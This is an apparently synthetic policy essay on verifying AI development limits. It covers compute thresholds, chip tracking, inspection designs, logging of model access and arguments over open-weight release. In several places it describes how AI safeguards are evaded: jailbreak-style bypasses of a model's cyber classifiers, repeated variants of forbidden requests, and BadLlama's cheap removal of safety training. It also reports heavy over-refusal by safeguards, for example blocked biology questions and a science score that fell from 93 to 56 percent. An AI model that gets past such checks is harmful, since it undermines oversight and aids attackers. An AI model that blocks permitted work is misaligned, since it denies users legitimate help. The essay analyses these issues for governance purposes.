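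States sometimes accept bans they cannot check. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but provides no way to verify compliance. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained about this on 7 December 2026. The United States gave up little by signing, because it had already renounced these weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them. The Soviet Union also signed but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades.

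A working group of the convention's members is still discussing compliance and verification, among other topics, and is to report to the next review conference, according to CBW Events, which tracks the negotiations. Some observers doubt that diplomats could agree on AI either. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) dismisses calls for an international agreement against using AI to make such weapons as "disconnected from reality".

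The convention suggests that a government will sign an unverifiable ban if it thinks it would lose little if others cheated. Few governments think this about advanced AI, so a treaty that limits AI training probably needs verification more than the convention did.

### Estimating training compute

Most proposals to limit AI training set a maximum number of arithmetic operations. Developers usually estimate how many operations a training run uses by multiplying the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, then multiplying by six. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

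Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The rule should count only the parameters a model uses for each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using the total number of parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, about 18 times as many.

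A second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their working speed and the training time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) assume that Nvidia's H100 chips run at half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, or about 10¹⁵ operations per second each. Sixteen of them would need 7.3 days to do 10²² operations and two years to do 10²⁴. By the same arithmetic, about 1,300 chips would reach 10²⁵ in 90 days. An inspector with both the model's specifications and the data centre's records could compare the two estimates and ask about any large difference.

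### Thresholds and self-declared figures

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Llama 3.1 is above this threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 is below it if one counts only the parameters used for each token.

The US executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold for most models at 10²⁶ training operations, the figure Illinois now uses to define a frontier model. It also required reports on computing clusters that had fast enough internal connections and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

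These thresholds rely on figures that developers and cloud companies supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check whether the figures were accurate or whether developers had disclosed every large training run. Reporting may still work reasonably well for large companies, which have many employees who know the true figures and much to lose from a false statement, but it is weak evidence about a developer that wants to hide a training run.

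Cloud companies could provide a partial check. Ansari cites classifiers that used signals such as a computer's power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. The customers in that research were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who are. The classifiers also don't cover companies that train on their own chips.

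A fixed threshold becomes less accurate in two ways. According to Ansari, the compute used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months, so more models cross the threshold each year and the regulator's workload grows. Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, by a factor of about three a year in the estimate Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take about 10²⁴ in 2026, well below the EU's threshold. The EU can revise the threshold, but the Act contains no formula for doing so automatically.

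Most treaty proposals have suggested lower thresholds than the EU's. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range. Some proposals would have governments review the threshold every year, and one pair of researchers suggested every couple of months. Scholefield and colleagues describe a threshold as an initial filter that selects models for closer examination. Their own treaty would require audits of models above the threshold and give a network of government AI safety institutes the power to pause development. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would then face an audit rather than a ban, so an imprecise threshold would do less damage.

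### Declaring chips and finding hidden ones

To verify a treaty limit, inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each cluster's location, chip types and, where available, serial numbers. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice of any transfer. Inspectors could then visit the clusters and count the chips.

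Clusters that a country has not declared are harder to find, especially small ones. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its footprint and power consumption, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their limit of 16 H100s is well below the size they expect foreign agencies to detect, so enforcing it would depend largely on each country's own police, sales records and informants.

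*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and then check that it stays at the location its owner declared, either in person or with the location checks proposed for exported chips. This would work less well for the millions of chips already sold.

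Monitoring power consumption is a poor substitute for tracking chips. It can reveal a large computing facility but not whether the facility is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often such methods raise false alarms, so an accusation based on electricity use alone would be easy to deny.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they could use what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of everything the chips did. Inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work to confirm that it gives the recorded results and takes the recorded time. They then add up the unexplained chip-hours and check whether these would have been enough for a prohibited training run.

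This standard can be very demanding. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, and a run of 10²⁴ operations uses about 281,000 of them. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of the cluster's time over a month, or 99.7 percent over a year. With a threshold of 10²⁵, the monthly figure falls to about 61 percent. A higher threshold is easier to verify but permits more powerful models.

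Random sampling reduces the number of records inspectors would have to check. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. But inspectors would need somewhere to repeat the recorded work. The operator would not want to send its model and data to a foreign government's computers, and the foreign government would not trust results produced on the operator's computers. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order".

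Baker and colleagues suggest six ways of gathering evidence, which they call layers. They think each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, and that several together would make up for one another's faults.

| Layer | What it would provide | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | A record, made by the chip, of what it ran | Some versions are on sale, but not for this purpose | The parties may not trust the chip's maker |
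| Network taps | A copy of data moving between chips, to compare with the declared work | Needs development, but could fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of how much the chips computed, to compare with declared work that inspectors repeat | Needs development, but could fit existing chips | Unsolved technical problems |
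| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Answers that inspectors can compare for inconsistencies | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence from agents and intercepted communications | Already exists | Other countries cannot easily check it |

If the last three layers each had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, at least one would expose it 87.5 percent of the time. The chances are probably not fully independent, because all three layers depend largely on what people know and say. The hardware layers would add a different kind of evidence, which is a good reason to develop them even if each has flaws.

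Baker and colleagues also suggest that this technology could replace some blanket bans. If American officials could verify what Chinese buyers did with AI chips, they could allow civilian uses and still prevent military ones. Officials relaxed the ban in January 2026, but without any such technology.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI and rated how close each was to being usable. Cloud companies' records, coarse power monitoring, trade data, export controls and physical inspections are available now. Tracking a chip's location with software and keeping an international chip register are a few steps from being usable. Chips that reliably count their own operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches need further research. A system in which several governments must each sign off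 before a training run can start is still speculative.

The tools available now mostly suit a government regulating companies on its own territory, while a treaty between rivals would need many of the least developed ones. A domestic regulator can threaten a cloud company with fines if its records are false, but a treaty inspector has to assume that a government with its own engineers and laboratories may be helping to falsify the records. Ansari argues that hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later.

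Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip tools would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to require the tools in every country that makes them. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and governments or chip makers may have made more progress in secret.

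Ansari also advises governments not to pass laws that depend on tools nobody has built, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility. This advice resembles the rule of permitting only what a regulator can verify, but Ansari recommends paying for research into the missing tools rather than banning the use.

Physical inspection is the main exception to the mismatch, since it suits a treaty and is available now. This makes Scher and Thiergart fairly optimistic. They accept that most of the technology needs years of work, but argue that governments could often make up for it by letting inspectors into data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1990, when they allowed each other to inspect and measure large underground nuclear tests. Better hardware would only partly settle the political question of whether China or the United States would let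 the other's inspectors into its best data centres.

The design by Cankaya and colleagues, published in June 2026, aims to let inspectors check data centres without learning their secrets. A device on every connection between a data centre and the outside world would calculate a hash of the data passing through. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if the data changes, but the data can't practically be reconstructed from it. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. The inspectors could later pick some hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would test whether the data fits the work the operator declared, without showing it to the inspectors.

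Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The operator could watch the line that carries the hashes to confirm that nothing else was leaving on it, and the inspectors could check that the operator had not altered the hashes. This matters because companies and armies will not accept an inspection that exposes their models.

The design would not stop a secret training run inside the data centre, though it is meant to make it hard to get the results out unrecorded. It does not help find undeclared data centres or determine which work a treaty should allow. It also assumes that the building has no other connection to the outside and that inspectors can repeat a model's calculations closely enough to compare them, which is still difficult. Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues have run a software simulation at about 39 million bits per second. A single data-centre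 connection typically carries 100 billion. They think a small team could build a demonstration within months, and they want security specialists to attack it before anyone relies on it.

### An agreement that would keep existing models running

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that shows how monitoring can expand what a strict treaty permits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, and believe that artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

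| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve, using listed methods |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for uses such as driverless cars and medicine |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
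| Keeping more computing power together than 16 H100s provide | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |
| Running existing models | Allowed if inspectors can confirm that the chips are not being used for prohibited work |

The last row is the clearest example in AI of a rule that permits what inspectors can verify. A data centre could keep using an existing model to answer questions as long as inspectors, cameras and meters confirmed that it was not training a new one. If the available methods could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Chip factories could keep operating only if the coalition could track what they made.

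Inspectors have a reasonable chance of telling whether chips are training a model or running one, at least with current methods. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it. Answering users' questions requires much less communication between chips. The coalition could therefore limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, which would make large training runs impractical but still allow the chips to run models.

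Without monitoring, Scher and colleagues would see a choice between accepting the risk and making sure nobody has the chips. Inspections would preserve many harmless uses of AI that destroying the world's AI chips would end. The nuclear non-proliferation regime works on the same principle. Countries without nuclear weapons may run reactors if the IAEA can confirm that they are not diverting material to bombs, and the agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to help check this.

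The training limit would still be a blanket ban. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead. Their threshold of 10²⁴ operations would prohibit training another DeepSeek-V3, a model that few people consider dangerous. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it. Inspectors might be able to verify the number of operations, but they would lack the capacity to assess which of the larger models would be safe.

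Some objections to the agreement apply even if the monitoring works perfectly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it. The United States would also lose its lead in AI, and the inspections could leak secrets or give governments a tool for surveillance. Baker and colleagues also worry about leaks and surveillance, and want to limit verification to very large computing projects and require several parties to approve any enforcement.

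### Efficiency gains and the ban on research

Better training methods would gradually undermine the agreement. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, 16 H100s could do after three years what would have taken 432 at the start. To maintain the same protection, the coalition would have to lower its limit from 16 H100s to less than one. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute about sevenfold.

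They would therefore ban research that makes general AI models more capable or would make the agreement harder to verify. Weak monitoring does widen the prohibition here, because nobody could monitor what people would later do with the research on small computers. But their belief that one violation could kill everyone is a more important reason for the ban.

The research ban would also be much harder to check than the limit on chips, because a new training method may begin as an idea in one person's notebook, which monitoring power use would not detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find out what these people were working on.

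Existing models are a further difficulty. The agreement lets them keep running because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think these models could do much to advance research towards superintelligence. That judgement is weaker now that AI developers use their models for a good deal of their research. If running a model can be dangerous, inspectors have to know what the model is working on as well as whether the chips are being used for training. Scher and colleagues expect a model's work to be much harder to verify, and possibly impossible. If it cannot be verified, their rule would require the owners to switch the chips off.

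## Logged access to powerful models, and models released openly

Inspectors who watch chips may never learn what a running model is working on, but the company that runs the model can record every request. Once the company publishes the model's parameters, other people can run copies that the company cannot monitor. Finding software flaws is a useful case for comparing the two situations, because a defender who wants to fix a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it may type the same request.

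| | Refusal to everyone | Logged access for identified users | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the skill | Only people who trick the safeguards | Approved users | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| What the developer sees | Blocked attempts | Requests, answers and actions | Downloads, at most |
| How it can respond to misuse | Improve the safeguards or close accounts | Close the account and report the user | It cannot recall existing copies |
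| Main cost | Defenders lose the tool | Privacy, staff time and wrongly rejected applicants | Attackers get the tool too |

### Blocking everyone

Anthropic launched one model in two versions on 9 June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of defenders, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable's classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation, block requests to write exploits, break into systems or find flaws that other widely available models cannot find.

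Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, do much of this work lawfully. Anthropic wrote that the difference is who does the work and with what authorisation, and that it expected to block such requests "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". This is almost exactly the monitoring explanation for a blanket ban, although it comes from a company protecting its own product rather than from a regulator. By October Anthropic had opened the blocked work to more of the users it could identify, but its public models still blocked most cybersecurity work, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

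US export controls had meanwhile led to a much broader cut-off. On 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards, the government barred foreign nationals from both versions, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

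Because monitoring was weak, a restriction on some users became a ban on all of them. The order took effect immediately, which left no time to build a way to check users' nationality. Even the identity checks that Anthropic now runs for security professionals might not be enough, because it accepts driving licences, which often don't show nationality.

Fable's safeguards also block some requests that Anthropic expects to be harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable than for earlier models so that fewer dangerous requests would get through. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that the safeguards diverted fewer than 5 percent of sessions to a weaker model. That figure includes both justified and mistaken blocks, and covers biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity.

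Other evidence suggests the mistakes were common in some fields. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards lowered Fable's score on a test of graduate-level science from 93 percent to 56 percent in independent testing. A later version, Fable 5.1, interrupts programmers about 60 percent less often per session, according to a company statement that Kelly quotes on a software vendor's blog.

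### Who can get access

Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse fewer requests from security professionals who pass their checks, Anthropic through its Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI through Daybreak.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Defense Access only | Daybreak Blue only, from age 18 |
| Organisations doing defensive work | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Professional penetration testers | Red Team Access, for up to 75 users per organisation | Daybreak Red, for approved organisations |
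| The most sensitive work | Specialized Access, for up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | GPT-6 Cyber, which needs a further approval |
| Work for outside customers | Needs separate approval | Not allowed, except through a partner programme |

An individual who applies to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two days. The requirements are stricter for testing firms, which can qualify with an accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. Smaller firms without either need certified testers and evidence of recent work. OpenAI also asks applicants about their security work, and says that buying its products does not guarantee approval.

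OpenAI also protects the accounts of approved individuals, since anyone who stole an approved tester's password would otherwise have the same access as the tester. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that these individuals had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September 2026. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October.

These checks verify identity much better than purpose. A passport shows who an applicant is but not whether a hospital has agreed to let that person attack its network. For in-house red teams, Anthropic wants confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the applicant provides it. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* similarly requires customers to report suspected misuse by their own staff. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges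 that the checks will not prevent all misuse.

By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many applicants it rejected, how many rejections were mistakes, or how many approved users it caught misusing the models. There are only anecdotes. In the forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, for example, a user reports that OpenAI turned them down after they passed its outside identity check, although Anthropic had approved them instantly. Without such figures, nobody outside the companies can estimate the detection rate or the burden on honest users.

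### What the companies keep, and for how long

Anthropic keeps the prompts and outputs of its strongest models for 30 days, then deletes them unless an automated system has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. By default its staff cannot read this data, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in certain cases, such as when the automated system flags a conversation.

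OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer where the law or safety requires it. The logs may contain prompts, responses and results from automated classifiers. Customers can apply for "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not store their content in these logs. Approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention.

Anthropic requires data retention in its security programme, with some exemptions. An organisation that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme's models for its own internal security work with zero data retention. Anthropic therefore knows who some of the most capable users are but does not fully log their use.

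Victims may not discover an attack until more than thirty days after it was planned. By then the company has deleted the conversations its classifier missed, which are the ones investigators would most want to read. If a hospital discovers a break-in 45 days after an attacker used a model to plan it, the relevant conversation will be gone unless a classifier flagged it at the time.

### What a useful log contains

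If a tester asks a model to find a way past a login page, an investigator will later need more than the words of the request to tell whether this was lawful.

| Entry | What it helps an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| User | Who was responsible, and whether several accounts were working together |
| Model and safeguard version | Whether the same request would produce the same behaviour again |
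| Request and answer | What the user wanted and what the model provided |
| Tool actions | Which commands the model ran, and against which computers |
| Time of each step | The order of events, and whether they match the victim's own records |

The tool actions matter most when a model works as an agent. The tester and a thief might make identical requests, but the address of the server shows whose login page the model attacked. An investigator can compare that address with the list of systems the client agreed to have tested.

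A regulator also has to know whether the log of conversations is complete. Anthropic keeps a tamper-proof record of every time a reviewer reads a customer's data. That record protects customers from staff snooping, but it does not prove that the log contains every conversation.

Cryptography can help regulators detect deletions from the log. Each entry can include a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous one. If the company gives the regulator the latest hash every day, it cannot later remove or alter an entry without breaking the chain of hashes. But this method cannot detect sessions that the company never recorded.

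A regulator could look for sessions missing from the log by comparing it with invoices, since business customers often pay according to how much text a model processes. It could also run test sessions through ordinary accounts and then ask for the records. If the log randomly omitted 2 percent of sessions, 150 test sessions would have about a 95 percent chance of exposing the gap. This test would not catch a company that left out only one favoured customer, so the regulator would also need some of that customer's own records.

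### Europe's logging rules

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Suppliers and the organisations that use the systems must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Authorities can demand the supplier's logs if they give reasons.

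For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act requires logs to record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. It does not specify the exact entries for most other systems, so a supplier could keep its logs for six months and still find that they lack what an investigator needs.

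None of these duties applies yet. The EU's 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Finding software flaws is not on the list. The separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models set no minimum period for keeping conversations.

### Why most alerts are false

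A complete log is of little use if nobody can find the harmful sessions in it. Suppose that 100 of a million sessions are harmful, and that a detector catches 90 percent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others.

It finds 90 of the 100 harmful sessions. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless sessions, which is 9,999. The company therefore has 10,089 alerts, and only about one in 112 comes from a harmful session.

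If each alert takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 1,680 hours. A company that handles a million sessions a day would need about 240 people, each reviewing alerts for seven hours a day. A company that handles a million sessions a month would need about 12.

| Detector | Alerts | Real cases among them | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90 percent, wrongly flags 1 percent | 10,089 | 90 | About 1,680 |
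| Catches 99 percent, wrongly flags 1 percent | 10,098 | 99 | About 1,680 |
| Catches 90 percent, wrongly flags 0.1 percent | 1,090 | 90 | About 180 |

Reducing false alarms therefore saves far more work than catching more attackers does. Staffing also limits the detection rate. If the company in the first row had only 24 reviewers for its million daily sessions, and they read a random tenth of the alerts, they would find nine of the 100 harmful sessions. The detection rate would then fall from 90 percent in the laboratory to 9 percent in practice, far below the 42 percent threshold in the earlier hypothetical example.

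Reviewing the most severe alerts first would be better than choosing alerts at random. AI systems could do some of the reading, though METR's AI assistants made mistakes when they analysed the Hugging Face attack. The company could also block every flagged session automatically. This would need no reviewers but would interrupt 9,999 harmless sessions, the same kind of disruption that Fable's safety margin causes users.

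Restricting access to approved testers leaves fewer sessions to monitor but probably raises the rate of false alerts. At the same 1 percent error rate, ten thousand sessions would produce only about 100 false alerts. However, testers imitate attackers as part of their job, so a detector would probably flag far more of their sessions. If it flagged 20 percent, there would be 2,000 alerts. A reviewer who knows a tester's employer can ask for the contract that authorised the work, which is impossible with an anonymous user.

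### The case for keeping nothing

A log of security work is dangerous to store. It may contain a bank's source code and a list of flaws the bank has not yet fixed, so a thief who copied the log would not have to search for the flaws. Lawyers, hospitals and drug companies must also keep clients' or patients' information secret. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that customers have to tell their own clients about any new company that holds their data. Forrester warned that safety monitoring now sits close to "potential government visibility".

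OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues for retaining no data because nobody can steal, leak or demand a conversation that OpenAI does not have. It also argues that an automated system can still check each request as it arrives and discard it afterwards.

Some attacks are visible only across many requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attack. An attacker can also send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one works. Anthropic cited this technique when it introduced its 30-day retention rule, which applied even to business customers whose data it had not previously kept.

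Both companies have since looked for a compromise. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun testing its version, Private Safety Processing, with early customers in August. Anthropic planned to introduce its own, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in phases from autumn 2026. Both systems let customers keep the log on computers they control while automated systems search for patterns across sessions.

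Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems differ mainly in who learns about an alert. Anthropic's system sends alerts to the customer, whose own staff review them, and requires no human review by Anthropic. OpenAI's system also gives the customer the full alert, but OpenAI learns the alert's category and severity and can act against the account.

Anthropic's arrangement should work well against a stolen password or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to know about both. It would work badly if the customer were a front company for criminals, who would be reviewing alerts about themselves. OpenAI could suspend such a customer without reading its data. But if only about one alert in 112 is real, an alert's category and severity rating are weak grounds for a suspension, and an innocent customer might have to hand over the private content to prove its innocence.

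A regulator would have to go to the customer to read either kind of log. Daily hashes of the logs, deposited outside the customer's control, would at least reveal later tampering. The designs protect business secrets better than ordinary logging does, but they make independent verification harder, and no published results yet show how much misuse they catch.

### When the developer sees nothing

People who run an open-weight model privately do not have to keep a log, and they can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, while largely preserving its other abilities. The developer cannot stop misuse by closing an account, and releasing a corrected version does not replace the copies people already have. A cloud company may notice a customer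 renting many chips, but ordinary use of a model is much harder to recognize than a large training run.

Publication is easy to observe. If a government banned an American company from releasing a model, it could detect a violation by checking the company's website. It could hardly enforce a ban on private use after the release. A government that wants to restrict open models therefore has to act before publication, when it has the least evidence about how people will use them.

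In 2024, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that the government not restrict open release at that time. The agency thought the evidence was too weak either to justify limits or to rule them out for good. It proposed that officials collect evidence of risks, compare it with agreed warning signs and act if those signs appeared.

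This proposal was to monitor the world rather than individual users. Its findings could inform decisions about the next model, but officials could not withdraw a model that had already been published, even with evidence that it was dangerous. Misuse of the best closed models may give some advance warning of what open models will soon make possible, provided closed developers keep logs and share what they find.

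The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left developers to decide whether to release their models openly and called for the federal government to create a supportive environment for open models. Congress has not since passed a law limiting their release. The EU AI Act excuses developers of openly licensed general-purpose models from most documentation duties, unless the model presents systemic risks.

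American export controls generally do not cover technology that is already public, which produces an odd result. In June 2026 they applied to Fable, whose developer could log its users and switch it off, but the same kind of order could not have recalled an open-weight model from people who had already downloaded it.

### Arguments over limiting open release

The best argument for limiting open release is that it cannot be undone. If a closed model turns out to help attackers more than its developer expected, the developer can block the requests the same day. Attackers who have downloaded an open model keep the capability for as long as they keep the files, while defenders have to find and fix every flaw the model can discover.

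Supporters of open release answer that defenders need these models too. A volunteer who maintains free software in a country where identity checks often fail may not qualify for Daybreak. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers to look for flaws in its software without revealing them to an AI company. Researchers can study an open model's internal workings. Security specialists have long argued that publishing information about flaws usually helps defenders more than attackers, but this assumes defenders can fix the flaws quickly enough.

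Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. In its account of the June bypass, Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the flaws that Fable had found, and that every model it tested could produce the one exploit. The tested models included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese developer known for open-weight models. Limits on a new open model with only those abilities would have protected almost nobody. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor, but outsiders with access to the same flaws and models could repeat the test.

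The same reasoning supports limits on a model that is well ahead of everything already public, though delaying an open release helps only if defenders use the time to fix flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group in April 2026 so that defenders could make repairs before similar models spread, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the group had about 50 organisations before it expanded in June. Its members found many flaws, but Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that the project had not yet reduced the risk enough.

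Before publishing an open model, a developer can also test how dangerous an attacker might make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained the company's open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its threshold for high risk, and this result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. Such a test measures only what one team achieved with the methods of 2025, while attackers can keep improving a published model for years.

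A rule could require someone other than the developer to run this kind of test, and permit open release when the retrained model adds little to what is already available. Officials could verify that the test took place, but judging whether it was good enough would require the kind of assessment that regulators find hardest. The rule would also bind only developers the government can regulate. If a foreign company published an equally capable model, American limits would keep American developers out of the market, but attackers could still obtain the skill.
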